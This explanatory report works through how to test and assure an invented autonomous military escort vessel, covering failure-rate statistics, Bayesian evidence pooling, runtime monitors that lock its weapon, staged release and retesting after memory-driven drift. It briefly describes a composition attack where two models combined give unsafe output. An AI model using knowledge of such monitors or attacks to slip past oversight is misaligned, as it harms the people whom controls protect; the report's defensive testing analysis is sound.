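Allowing a few failures in a longer test reduces the supplier's risk without raising the buyer's.

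| Wrongful engagements allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of failing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 2,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 95% | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 95% | 61% | 3% |

A vessel exactly at the limit nearly always fails the zero-failure test, so suppliers need to design for a much lower failure rate. To have a 90% chance of passing, a vessel needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. This matters to the buyer too, because suppliers may charge for the risk or decline to bid, and rejecting a good vessel leaves the convoy with whatever protection it had before.

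British practice makes both risks explicit. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems' *Reliability Demonstration Plans* (R&M stands for reliability and maintainability) has the customer and supplier agree on two values: the worst performance the customer will accept and the better performance the supplier aims for. The ratio between them is usually 1.5 to 3, and often 2. For the escort, a ratio of 2 means that a vessel with one wrongful engagement per 1,000 encounters should usually fail, and one with half that rate should usually pass. Holding each side's risk to 10% takes about 19,000 encounters, with up to 13 wrongful engagements allowed. This is statistically sound, but most officials would be reluctant to defend passing a vessel that had tried to fire on 13 fishing boats.

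### Deciding when to stop

Suppose the escort makes one wrongful engagement during the 2,995 encounters. The programme office proposes extending the test to 4,740 encounters, because a test of that length allows one. Either test would be valid if the tester had chosen it at the start. Extending the test only after the vessel has failed gives it another chance to pass, and raises the buyer's risk from 5% to about 7.6%. If a second wrongful engagement leads to another extension, to 6,290 encounters, the risk reaches about 9.4%.

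*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) warns robotics researchers against adding trials to a finished test for this reason. Likewise, *AnyRank* (2026) warns that deciding to stop early based on the results produces too many false positives unless the test corrects for it.

A sequential test has this correction built in. The tester sets rules before the first trial for when to accept, reject or continue. A simple version for the escort has two stages. The buyer accepts it after 3,500 clean encounters. If it makes one wrongful engagement in that time, it continues to 5,175 and passes if it makes no more. A second wrongful engagement ends the test. The buyer's risk is still 5%:

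> 0.999^3,500 + 3,500 × 0.001 × 0.999^5,174 ≈ 0.030 + 0.020 = 0.050

A vessel with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would need about 3,800 encounters on average. The fixed test that allows one failure would need about 4,600, even if the tester stopped at the second failure. The supplier's risk is about the same in both tests, at 8 to 9%.

Other plans, called sequential plans, allow a decision after any encounter. The British manual reprints one from an American handbook, with the performance ratio of 2 described above. When the plan is converted to the escort's limit, the vessel passes after 4,400 encounters with no failures, 5,790 with one, or 7,180 with two. It is rejected if a third failure comes within the first 700. A vessel ten times better than the limit would have about an 89% chance of passing by encounter 5,790, far sooner than in the 19,000-encounter test. The comparison slightly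 favors the sequential plan, because rounding raises its risks of a wrong decision from the intended 10% to nearly 13% each. The plan can also run to 20,600 encounters, and it may take longer than a fixed test if the vessel's true rate lies between the two agreed values. The buyer therefore has to budget for the maximum, even though the test may end much sooner.

Snyder and colleagues report that their sequential method needs up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential methods for choosing between two robot control programs, so the figure doesn't predict the saving for the escort. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores. The escort's score might be how close it came to firing, which would let the tester detect differences between two software versions sooner than by waiting for either to shoot. The tester couldn't use that score to certify that the escort stays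 within the limit without knowing how often coming that close leads to a shot.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The simulation plan for the escort runs each of 60 combinations of conditions 100 times, with fishermen aboard the approaching boat. If the escort handles a trawler at dusk correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the next 99 runs add less information than 99 new situations would. The total of 6,000 encounters may therefore be too few, even though it appears to be twice what the zero-failure test needs.

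Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. At 0, repeated runs are as informative as new scenarios. At 1, every run of a scenario gives the same result and repeats add nothing. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula from Kish's work on surveys in 1965 for the design effect, which is how much the correlation inflates the variance of an estimate. If ρ is the correlation and B is the number of runs per scenario:

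> design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

With 50 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.9. The 2,995 runs therefore give about as much information as 2,995 / 5.9 ≈ 508 independent runs. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 170, instead of the 1 in 1,000 that 2,995 independent runs would give.

Adding scenarios helps much more than adding repeats. At the same correlation, the tester could get the equivalent of 2,995 independent runs from about 17,700 runs in 354 scenarios, or from about 4,200 runs in 840 scenarios. Repeating the original 60 combinations, however many times, can't give the equivalent of more than 600 independent runs (60 ÷ 0.1). Varying the boats, headings and weather within each combination would help if the variations affect what the escort does.

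The correlation is hard to estimate because a test with no failures can't show how strongly failures cluster by scenario. The tester has to estimate it from near misses or an earlier version's failures. The formula is also only a rough guide when failures are rare. It implies that a vessel exactly at the limit would pass the 2,995-run test about 60% of the time. The beta-binomial, another standard model of clustered failures, gives about 35% for the same correlation. Both are far above the 5% risk the buyer thought it was accepting.

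Live trials have the same problem. Sixty encounters with the same two hired trawlers in one week of good weather aren't sixty independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers another kind of dependence, in which a failure on one run changes the chance of failure on the next. An escort that remembers earlier encounters could show this dependence.

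### Combining simulated, live and earlier results

Running 2,995 live encounters at ten a day would take about ten months. A buyer who can't wait that long will want to count simulated runs and results from earlier software as well. Bayesian statistics allows this. The tester starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is before the trial, and updates it with each result.

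In a hypothetical example, a tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n encounters without a failure, the probability that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 is 0.999^(n+1), so this starting assumption has the same effect as one extra failure-free encounter. The tester chooses to count a simulated run as a quarter of a live encounter, and an encounter with the previous software version as half of one.

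| Source | Clean encounters | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | 1 |
| Simulation, after allowing for repeated scenarios | 10,000 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| Previous version at sea | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Current version at sea | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | | | 3,061 |

> Probability that the escort is within the limit: 1 − 0.999^3,061 ≈ 95.3%

The escort passes, but it would have passed even before the current version went to sea, because the answer without the 60 live trials would be 95.0%. If the tester had weighted simulated runs at 0.1 instead, the answer would be 79%. Whether the escort passes therefore depends on the weights, which the trial data don't determine.

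Pooling can also hide a conflict between sources. Suppose the escort wrongly engages one boat in the 60 live trials. The pooled calculation still gives an 81% chance that the escort is within the limit, but this drops to 11% if the tester leaves out the simulation. An escort within the limit would have less than a 6% chance of any wrongful engagement in 60 encounters, so the simulator may well be wrong about something that matters. The test plan should require the tester to check whether the sources agree before combining them, and should fix the weights before anyone sees the live results.

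Pooled records also have to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that record a classifier's failures but not whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the escort, a log from an earlier patrol that lists only "four identification errors" is a poor basis for a civilian-harm claim, because the escort could have mistaken fishermen for attackers or attackers for fishermen.

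Using a prior to reduce testing has a long history. *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure* set out a version for nuclear reactor safety components that engineers could work through without a computer. The usual objection is that a convenient prior can replace evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to self-driving cars, partly answers this. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below some figure, and then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic result.

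Suppose the escort's assessor is 80% confident before the trial that its rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts that 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above the limit of 1 in 1,000. After n clean encounters:

> confidence = 0.8 × 0.9999^n ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

This method reaches 95% after about 1,730 encounters. An assessor who starts at 95% needs none, one who starts at 90% needs about 830, and one who starts at 50% needs about 3,270, which is more than the ordinary test requires. The method removes optimism about the details of the prior, but not about the starting figure.

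That figure therefore needs its own evidence. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that prior knowledge could help substantially if a car's design justifies strong expectations of safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) agrees that such knowledge could reduce testing to a feasible amount. But a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After four good vessels from the same shipyard, the probability that the next is good would be 83%. Reaching 95% would take 18 good vessels, all similar to the new one.

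### When the limit is very low

The buyer might set a separate limit for ferries, such as one wrongful engagement per million encounters. Showing that the system meets this limit would take about 3 million encounters without a failure, or some 820 years at ten a day.

Two papers from 1993 made this a standard argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce a failure. Fixing faults as they are found doesn't shorten the testing enough. For six experimental programs, a model of how reliability improves with each fix implied that just finding the last fault that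 had to be removed would take at least 45,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for a given time without failing has only an even chance of running as long again. The 2,995 clean encounters would therefore give roughly even odds of another 2,995 clean ones. Littlewood and Strigini also used failure data from a command and control system to show how slowly debugging improves reliability. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Combining tests with other evidence helped, but not enough for the most demanding requirements.

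Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that seldom has to act and that testers can run much faster than real time. The escort fits fairly well, because it might meet a ferry once a day and a simulator might run the encounter in a second. Three million encounters would then take 35 days. But the claim would depend on the simulator getting ferries wrong no more than about once in a million encounters. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and wrote more generally that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the test oracle now mattered more.

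They stood by their original message but rejected a common reading of it. Others had taken them to mean that nobody could support a claim beyond a fixed limit, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They replied that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Ashmore (2014) takes a similar middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Dstl. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The escort's limit for ferries is out of reach, but its limit for ordinary boats is achievable, though demanding.

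More revealing trials can also provide stronger evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company's research lab, measures a trial by how differently good and bad systems perform in it. Suppose the escort's red team can provoke a bad vessel into firing on a civilian boat in 90% of attempts, but a good one in only 10%. One failed attempt makes the odds that the vessel is bad nine times lower (0.1 ÷ 0.9). By comparison, sixty clean encounters with ordinary traffic lower the odds that a vessel is at the limit, rather than ten times better, by only about 5%. The tester would first need to try the attack on vessels known to be good or bad, though, because an attack that fools neither provides no evidence.

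Weapon buyers already accept some claims they can't test directly. Sparrow and colleagues point out that US forces field explosives after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in ten million. That analysis rests on how the materials and safety devices behave. No comparable theory predicts how a learned model will classify a ferry in bad light, so buyers shouldn't accept the same kind of assurance for it.

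### When an opponent chooses the encounters

All these calculations assume that testers draw the trials from the conditions in which the escort will work. Road testing needs the same assumption, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that even there, tests built from selected scenarios lack a rigorous basis for deciding when to stop and how much risk remains. Sparrow and colleagues go further for military autonomy and expect the right mix of conditions to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". An adversary can also change that mix in response to what the escort does.

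In an invented case, the escort fires on 1 in 20 trawlers towing a skiff, and never on any other civilian boat. Such trawlers make up 1 in 200 civilian boats in the strait.

> Before the attackers notice: 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.25 wrongful engagements per 1,000 civilian boats
>
> After they pay fishermen to tow skiffs, so that 1 in 10 boats does: 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 per 1,000

The escort's mistake rate was a quarter of the limit and is now five times the limit, although its software hasn't changed. The attackers have a good reason to cause this change, since each mistake gives the fishing fleet a reason to side with them. The original test could have missed the danger even if it was large and honestly run. It had a 47% chance of finding no mistakes in 2,995 encounters, and that result would have been correct, but only for the old traffic.

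The buyer can ask for a stronger claim, that the escort stays within the limit in every listed condition, however common each becomes. Testing this for the 60 combinations would take 2,995 independent encounters for each, or 179,700 in all. The list might still omit some conditions, such as trawlers towing skiffs, so a red team can look for them. If the team tries 20 times to make the escort fire on a fishing boat and fails each time, the upper bound on its chance of success per attempt is about 14%, assuming the attempts are independent. The bound applies only to this team and its budget, and attackers in the strait will have more time to look for weaknesses.

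## Runtime limits, staged release and retesting after changes

Testing alone couldn't show that the escort meets the invented ferry limit of one wrongful engagement per million encounters, because that would take about 3 million trials. The buyer can make the claim easier to test by restricting what the escort can do. A runtime limit is a rule, such as a closed area, enforced while the system operates by separate software or hardware called a monitor.

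Suppose the ferries in the strait are at least 60 metres long and the attackers' boats are under 15. A monitor with its own radar cuts power to the escort's weapon whenever the target measures more than 25 metres. The escort can then fire at a ferry only if two things go wrong:

> chance of firing at a ferry = chance that the escort tries to × chance that the monitor fails to stop it

If each chance is at most 1 in 1,000, their product is at most 1 in a million. Showing that each limit holds takes 2,995 trials without a failure, so about 6,000 trials replace 3 million, although the confidence that both limits hold may be as low as 90%. Testers can use a bench to send the monitor thousands of orders to fire at simulated ferries, without waiting for the escort to make a mistake.

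The calculation should use the monitor's failure rate in situations where the escort makes mistakes, which may be higher than its average rate. In heavy rain, for instance, both radars might register a ferry as a cluster of small boats. If the monitor misses 1 in 10 of the escort's mistakes, the escort fires at 1 ferry in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. The tester should therefore replay to the monitor every scene in which the escort made a mistake.

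### Verifying the monitor and the handover

The escort's monitor would unlock the weapon only if the target is inside the marked area, the time is within the period the commander authorised, the target belongs to a class the escort may attack, and no recall is in force. Because sensors and radio links fail, each condition can be true, false or unknown. That makes 81 combinations (3^4), and the weapon should unlock in only one. Faults can also appear when conditions change, so the tester stages all 6,480 changes from one combination to another (81 × 80). At one per second, a bench can run them in under two hours. This tests the monitor's logic completely if the monitor keeps no other memory, though any timers need their own tests. Nobody can list every case like this for the learning system that the monitor limits.

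Richard and colleagues describe several ways to build such checks. In one, a checker sits between an AI's output and the tool that would carry it out, and blocks any action that breaks a written rule. In another, developers prove before deployment that a policy has the required properties, so the fielded software only has to compare each proposed action with the policy. A looser version guarantees only that the system will obey with at least a stated probability. That guarantee wouldn't suit the escort's area rule, which allows no shots outside the boundary.

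The tester also has to check the measurements the monitor relies on. A monitor that shared the escort's navigation would repeat the escort's errors, so it needs its own position source. It also needs a margin for error, so if it can misplace a target by up to 50 metres, it should unlock the weapon only when it measures the target at least 50 metres inside the permitted area. This leaves a strip along the edge of the area where the escort can't fire at attackers.

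An autonomous system needs a backup that takes over when it is about to break a rule. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) describe a US Air Force project in which safety software takes control of a test drone from less tested software if the drone enters forbidden conditions. They work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the Pentagon. They add that a human operator can stand in for the safety software in early trials, but only where a person can really oversee the task.

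For the escort, a safe action involves more than locking the weapon, because the vessel is still moving and the convoy may still be under attack. The commander wants the vessel to close on the convoy if it loses its position, so a simple autopilot might take over the steering. The tester should trigger the handover at difficult moments, such as at full speed 100 metres from a freighter, between two shots, or with the radio dead. The tester should also make the measured position jump back and forth across the boundary, and check that the weapon stays locked until the reading has been steady for several seconds. Fifty-nine handovers without a failure would show that at least 95% succeed, but a handover cannot undo a shot already fired or remove a propeller-fouling line already in the water.

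A monitor that locks the weapon too often is also a problem. If the escort would otherwise stop 95% of attackers, and the monitor wrongly locks the weapon in 1 attack in 10, the escort stops only about 86%, which is below the required 18 in 20 (90%).

### Wrong beliefs

No monitor of this kind can detect that the escort has mistaken a fishing boat for an attacker. In a hypothetical trial with 5,000 civilian boats, the escort makes ten wrongful engagements: three outside the area, one after a recall, and six inside the area against fishing boats it mistakes for attackers. A perfect monitor would prevent the first four, reducing the rate from 2 per 1,000 boats to 1.2, which is still over the limit.

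The length rule protects ferries because they are physically unlike the attackers' boats, but a fisherman and an attacker may own identical skiffs. The maker could give the monitor its own camera and trained classifier, but the monitor would then be a second learning system that also needs thousands of trials. Camacho (2026), in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, recommends blocking actions when the AI's confidence is too low and falling back on simpler logic or a human operator. This helps when the AI is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong. Camacho works for a company that sells software-testing tools, so the article is weak evidence for how well such checks perform.

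The limit on ordinary civilian boats therefore still needs the large test. The escort's ability to protect the convoy also needs its own trials, because the monitor can't provide that ability.

### Recording and graded autonomy

Porter and colleagues propose two ways to collect evidence that a test range can't provide. One is to give almost every autonomous system a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", which would record its inputs, actions and intermediate steps and send them to testers over secure links. Human note-takers can't keep up, and their notes leave out details that affect the machine. Two encounters that an observer would describe as "trawler at dusk" may give the escort's software quite different inputs.

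The recordings would come from exercises and operations as well as trials. They need protection because an enemy could read them to work out how the system makes decisions, or alter them to corrupt its training or test results. The buyer needs a contractual right to the data and the decision software. Porter and colleagues report that makers' claims to trade secrets have already prevented testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems work.

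Their other proposal, graded autonomy with limited fielding, is for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. It copies the training of hospital doctors. New doctors do low-risk work under supervision, and senior staff ask them what they would do in harder cases. As the doctors show competence, senior staff supervise them less and give them riskier tasks. Similarly, an uncrewed fighter might enter service for reconnaissance only and record "shadow" decisions, meaning what it would have done with permission to attack. If these were good enough, the next approval might allow electronic attack on equipment, with a person approving each engagement.

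Porter and colleagues propose this process but offer no results from a system that went through it. Shadow decisions have two weaknesses as evidence. They don't show what would have happened after a shot, because the escort doesn't actually fire and the boat carries on as before. Also, in a real strait, nobody may know who was aboard. To be cautious, the escort's tester could count every shadow shot as wrongful unless the boat later proves hostile.

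### Three release stages for the escort

The plan below is a hypothetical example. It assumes that each transit passes 50 civilian boats, so 95 transits pass 4,750, slightly more than the 4,740 needed for a test that allows one failure. If the same fishing boats keep appearing, the tester will need more transits.

| Stage | What the escort may do | Evidence for entering | Condition for going back |
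|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, report and warn, with its weapon disconnected; a crewed boat defends the convoy | All 6,480 monitor tests and 59 handovers without a failure; passes on area, recall and lost position | A collision, or a false report that leads another unit to aim at a civilian boat: return to the test range |
| 2 | Fire only when the operator approves the shot | 95 transits with at most one shadow shot at a civilian boat; operators reject 29 planted bad requests in a row | A second request to fire on a civilian boat within 95 transits, or one that the operator approves |
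| 3 | Fire without asking, except within 100 metres of a fishing boat, while an operator watches | Another 95 transits with at most one bad request; passes on all nine criteria and the last red-team round; operators stop 29 planted bad shots in a row | Any wrongful engagement, any monitor failure, or expired evidence |

If operators reject 29 planted bad requests in a row, that shows with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of such requests. The planted requests must look like the escort's real mistakes, because operators see much the same sensor picture as the escort and may be fooled by the same things.

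A vessel exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each set of 95 transits, so it would rarely reach stage 3. A vessel ten times better would pass both sets about 85% of the time. Even that vessel would make a wrongful engagement about once in 200 transits at stage 3, and the rule would then send it back although its rate is well within the limit. This is reasonable, because the vessel has just fired on a civilian boat by mistake and the buyer should find out why. Any operator should be able to move the escort back a stage at once, but moving it forward should need the approval of whoever accepted it.

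At one transit a day, the escort needs more than six months to reach stage 3, and the convoy needs a crewed boat for at least the first three months. Staged release doesn't avoid the Pentagon's senior reviews. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) exempts weapons that need an operator's approval only if they have no autonomous mode. The escort's software includes the autonomous stage 3 mode from the start, so the escort could avoid the reviews only under the separate exemption for supervised defensive weapons.

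### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Staged release assumes that the vessel in stage 3 has not changed since it passed stage 2. Richard and colleagues question whether this assumption and seven others hold for agentic AI in command and control, the work of directing forces. Agentic AI systems pursue a goal through many steps, use software tools, keep memories and delegate work to other agents. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use such agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing" of it.

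The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from the US, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then examined what each practice assumes about the system under test and found eight assumptions, which fall into four groups. The last column applies these assumptions to an escort whose planner is an agent.

| Group | Assumption | What could break it on the escort |
|---|---|---|
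| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that a few samples can represent | Two changes of station look alike, but one exposes a freighter |
| Specifiability | Testers can list the inputs in advance | The escort chooses which radar or database to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms are fixed | An ally's patrol boat joins the network |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | An early difference changes every later step |
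| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The escort remembers past attacks |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The escort reorders its priorities during a transit |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Planning and navigation agents misread each other's messages |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and step in in time | Requests arrive faster than the operator can read them |

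Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight, so test results may satisfy a procedure without being evidence that the fielded system will behave as the tested one did. They propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case might still support.

Three claims concern what testers can specify: that the system is fit for a limited role and context, that testers can recognise a bad plan even when its result looks fine, and that software checks high-consequence actions before they happen. To define the limited role, the researchers borrow a practice from makers of self-driving cars, who declare the roads, weather and speeds they have designed for. The researchers concede that battlefield conditions are harder to list than road conditions.

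Another three criteria concern stability: whether testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, whether they can trace it to a cause and judge if it was justified, and whether they can get an authorised correction to every place that matters in time. To tell change from variation, testers must run the same task many times from the same starting memory. This is often neglected. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, the effects claimed for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs. Corrections are difficult because a false belief may survive in summaries and in other agents' memories after someone deletes the original.

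The remaining four concern groups of agents. Testers can measure how far the group's behavior departs from what tests of its members predicted, observe the messages between members, trace a failure to its origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. One experiment in the review shows why testing each model separately isn't enough. An attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time on their own. To trace failures, testers can plant known errors in messages and see how far they spread, using an existing list of 14 ways groups of agents fail.

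None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Richard and colleagues left it out because evidence about operators requires experiments with people, which were outside their review, and because nobody can tell whether an operator relies on a system appropriately without first knowing how well it performs. The gap is serious for the escort because stage 2 depends on the operator.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and formal frameworks are easier to find than the practical knowledge of test teams. They interviewed a dozen experts, chosen through personal contacts. They inferred the effects on testing from the properties of agents and ran no experiments. Many of the methods they recommend come from preprints or other fields, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The number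 240 therefore reflects how widely they read, not how many practices failed. Their argument provides a good list of things to check, but it doesn't show how badly any one assumption fails in a particular system.

It also suggests a cheaper approach for some buyers, which is to restrict the system so that the assumptions hold. An escort vessel that wipes its memory after every transit and can use only a fixed list of tools is easier to test. Richard and colleagues object that freezing memory can remove the ability the buyer wanted, such as handing over an up-to-date picture from one watch to the next. But a vessel that guards one strait may not need to keep information from earlier transits.

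### How a result goes out of date

Suppose the escort does keep notes from one transit to the next. Blue-hulled boats attack twice in a week, and the escort begins to treat blue hulls as suspicious. One fishing boat in ten is blue, and it now fires on 1 in 100 of them:

> 0.10 × 0.01 = 1 wrongful engagement per 1,000 civilian boats

This uses up the whole limit before any other mistakes are counted. The version number hasn't changed, so the configuration records still describe the vessel as it was when it passed. One of the command scenarios in the review has the same problem, where a system passes its picture of the sea from one watch officer to the next without marking which entries are its own guesses.

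A new tool can do similar damage. If the escort gains access to a fishing registry, it may start to treat every boat with a lapsed licence as a possible attacker. Changing a standing instruction or the rules for using a tool can also alter the escort's behaviour, even if the underlying model stays the same.

Testers can detect such changes by keeping an unchanged copy of the system, with the software and memory that passed the test. They regularly feed the copy recorded inputs from the fielded escort and compare the two systems' decisions. If the two usually label 3 boats in 1,000 differently, and this month they differ on 25, testers should retest the escort, though it may have improved rather than developed a fault.

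Porter and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon not field systems that learn continuously, because the changes may not be improvements. They suggest instead saving unusual encounters, checking the data, retraining the system periodically, testing it, and sending the same update to every copy. If a programme uses continuous learning anyway, they suggest simple checks that a unit can run often, more detailed checks by a visiting expert, and a periodic reset of every copy to a formally tested version.

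### A retest rule

The Department of Defense requires monitoring to identify when changes to a weapon's design or environment call for more testing. It also requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. It doesn't say how large a difference is substantial, so the escort's buyer has to write a more exact rule. Here is an invented example of such a rule for an escort in stage 3.

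| Change | What to repeat | Highest stage allowed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New marked area of a shape already tested | Boundary tests of the monitor | 3 |
| Monitor, its sensors or its settings | All monitor and handover tests | 1 |
| Recognition or planning software | All nine criteria, then 95 transits in each of stages 1 and 2 | 1 |
| New tool, data feed or standing instruction | Scenarios that use it, and a replay of recorded encounters | 2 |
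| Memory that differs from the accepted copy | Nothing if the crew restores the copy; otherwise, the same as for new software | 1 |
| New strait, traffic pattern or enemy tactic | Affected scenarios, a red-team round and 95 transits in each of stages 1 and 2 | 1 |
| New operators | The planted requests and shots | 1 |

Evidence also expires after 180 days even if nobody reports a change, and the escort then drops to stage 2. The buyer chose 180 days by judgment, because the fishing season changes about twice a year. A strait where opponents adapt faster might need 60. Because the drop is automatic, people who want to keep the escort in stage 3 have to produce new evidence. If evidence stayed valid until somebody objected, a busy staff might never object. The rule should also name the officer responsible for each expiry date.

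Under this rule, a supplier that updated the software every month would never get past stage 1. Replaying recorded encounters can screen out poor updates before they go to sea. If the old and new software make different decisions in 40 of 10,000 recorded encounters, officers can review those 40. But a recording can't show how a fisherman would have reacted to a different manoeuvre, so replay can't replace the transits. Porter and colleagues say they see no clear way to make this kind of retesting thorough, cheap and quick. The buyer's best option is probably to bundle updates and release them rarely. Urgent fixes could be released sooner, but the vessel would then stay in a lower stage.

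Current American policy encourages less retesting, at least for counter-drone weapons. A memo signed in September 2026 by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, forbids a repeat safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also tells officials to reuse other services' test results and to give interim or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a November version tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

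Much of this is sensible. Repeating an identical review wastes time, delay can lead to deaths, and a time-limited approval is close to the staged release above. The weak point is the phrase "material change", because someone has to notice a change before judging whether it is material. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a separate instruction, in force since September, that requires developers to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. That helps with changes developers make, but it wouldn't reveal what the escort has learned about blue hulls.

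Richard and colleagues look to civilian regulators for models. The US Food and Drug Administration's August 2024 guidance describes plans that authorise a limited range of future changes to a medical device in advance. For the escort, such a plan might authorise new marked areas whose shapes have already been tested, but not a retrained classifier. The guidance is too recent to have much of a track record, and the researchers report no results from it. They also suggest reopening approval when a system's behaviour changes, as they say aviation and nuclear power do.

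Aviation has a longer record, which includes the failure of the Boeing 737 MAX. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power to push the aircraft's nose down, without fully redoing the safety assessment. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A procedure for reviewing changes existed, but it depended heavily on the manufacturer to say how much a change mattered. The escort's buyer should therefore have someone other than the supplier classify each change.

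### People who didn't agree to the trial

If some evidence can come only from operations, the fishermen in the strait become part of a test they never agreed to join. Their situation differs from that of hospital patients, who can usually refuse treatment by a trainee, because fishermen can't choose which vessel guards a passing convoy. The buyer can warn the harbours and publish the marked area, but the fishermen still won't have consented.

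Shadow decisions partly answer this objection. In stage 1 the escort can't fire, so testers can learn what it would have done without exposing anyone to its weapon. The fishermen still face a risk of collision, and the escort records them at work. The test plan should restrict the recordings to testing, because if they later help someone choose targets, the trial will have harmed the people it was supposed to protect.

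Stages 2 and 3 put fishermen at risk. Releasing the escort is an ordinary military decision if the commander would do it on the evidence already available, even if the next 95 transits were going to produce no data. In that case, recording the transits makes the release safer because somebody will notice when the escort starts making mistakes. Crewed patrol boats make mistakes too, and often nobody counts them. If the commander would release the escort only to find out whether it is safe, the release is an experiment on the fishermen, and the escort should go back to the simulator or to trials with paid volunteers and the weapon locked.

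For the same reason, testers shouldn't try out riskier settings on real traffic. They can replay recordings to check whether the escort would have fired sooner with a lower threshold. An outside investigator should examine every wrongful engagement, and the buyer should set aside money for compensation before stage 2 begins. These measures don't amount to consent, and a fisherman whose boat the escort disables is still harmed while the evidence mainly benefits other people.

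## How the decision to accept is made

By the end of stage 1, the buyer of the invented escort has bench results, officers' verdicts, a red-team report and recordings from 95 transits. Someone must then decide whether the vessel may use its weapon. An assurance case presents this material as claims, evidence and argument.

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "by day, the escort wrongly engages at most 1 civilian boat in 1,000". The evidence is what testers observed, here no shadow shots at 3,750 civilian boats by day. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. For it to hold, the escort must make the same decisions with a live weapon, the boats it passed must resemble the ones it will meet, and its software must be unchanged since the test. A reviewer who doubts one of these conditions knows what further evidence to ask for.

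British policy follows the same structure. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, recommends that teams support their claims about testing with arguments and evidence, including how much of the operating envelope the tests covered. For riskier systems, it also calls for teams to record why they chose AI over existing technology. The escort's buyer would have to explain why a crewed patrol boat would be inadequate.

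### The case for the escort

All the results below are invented. The bounds are at 95% confidence. The acceptance official is the person who signs for the vessel on the buyer's behalf.

| Claim | Evidence | Upper bound or judges' score | What remains unknown | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day, it wrongly engages at most 1 civilian boat in 1,000 | 3,750 boats, no shadow shots | 1 in 1,250 | Whether attackers can change the traffic to cause mistakes | Commander |
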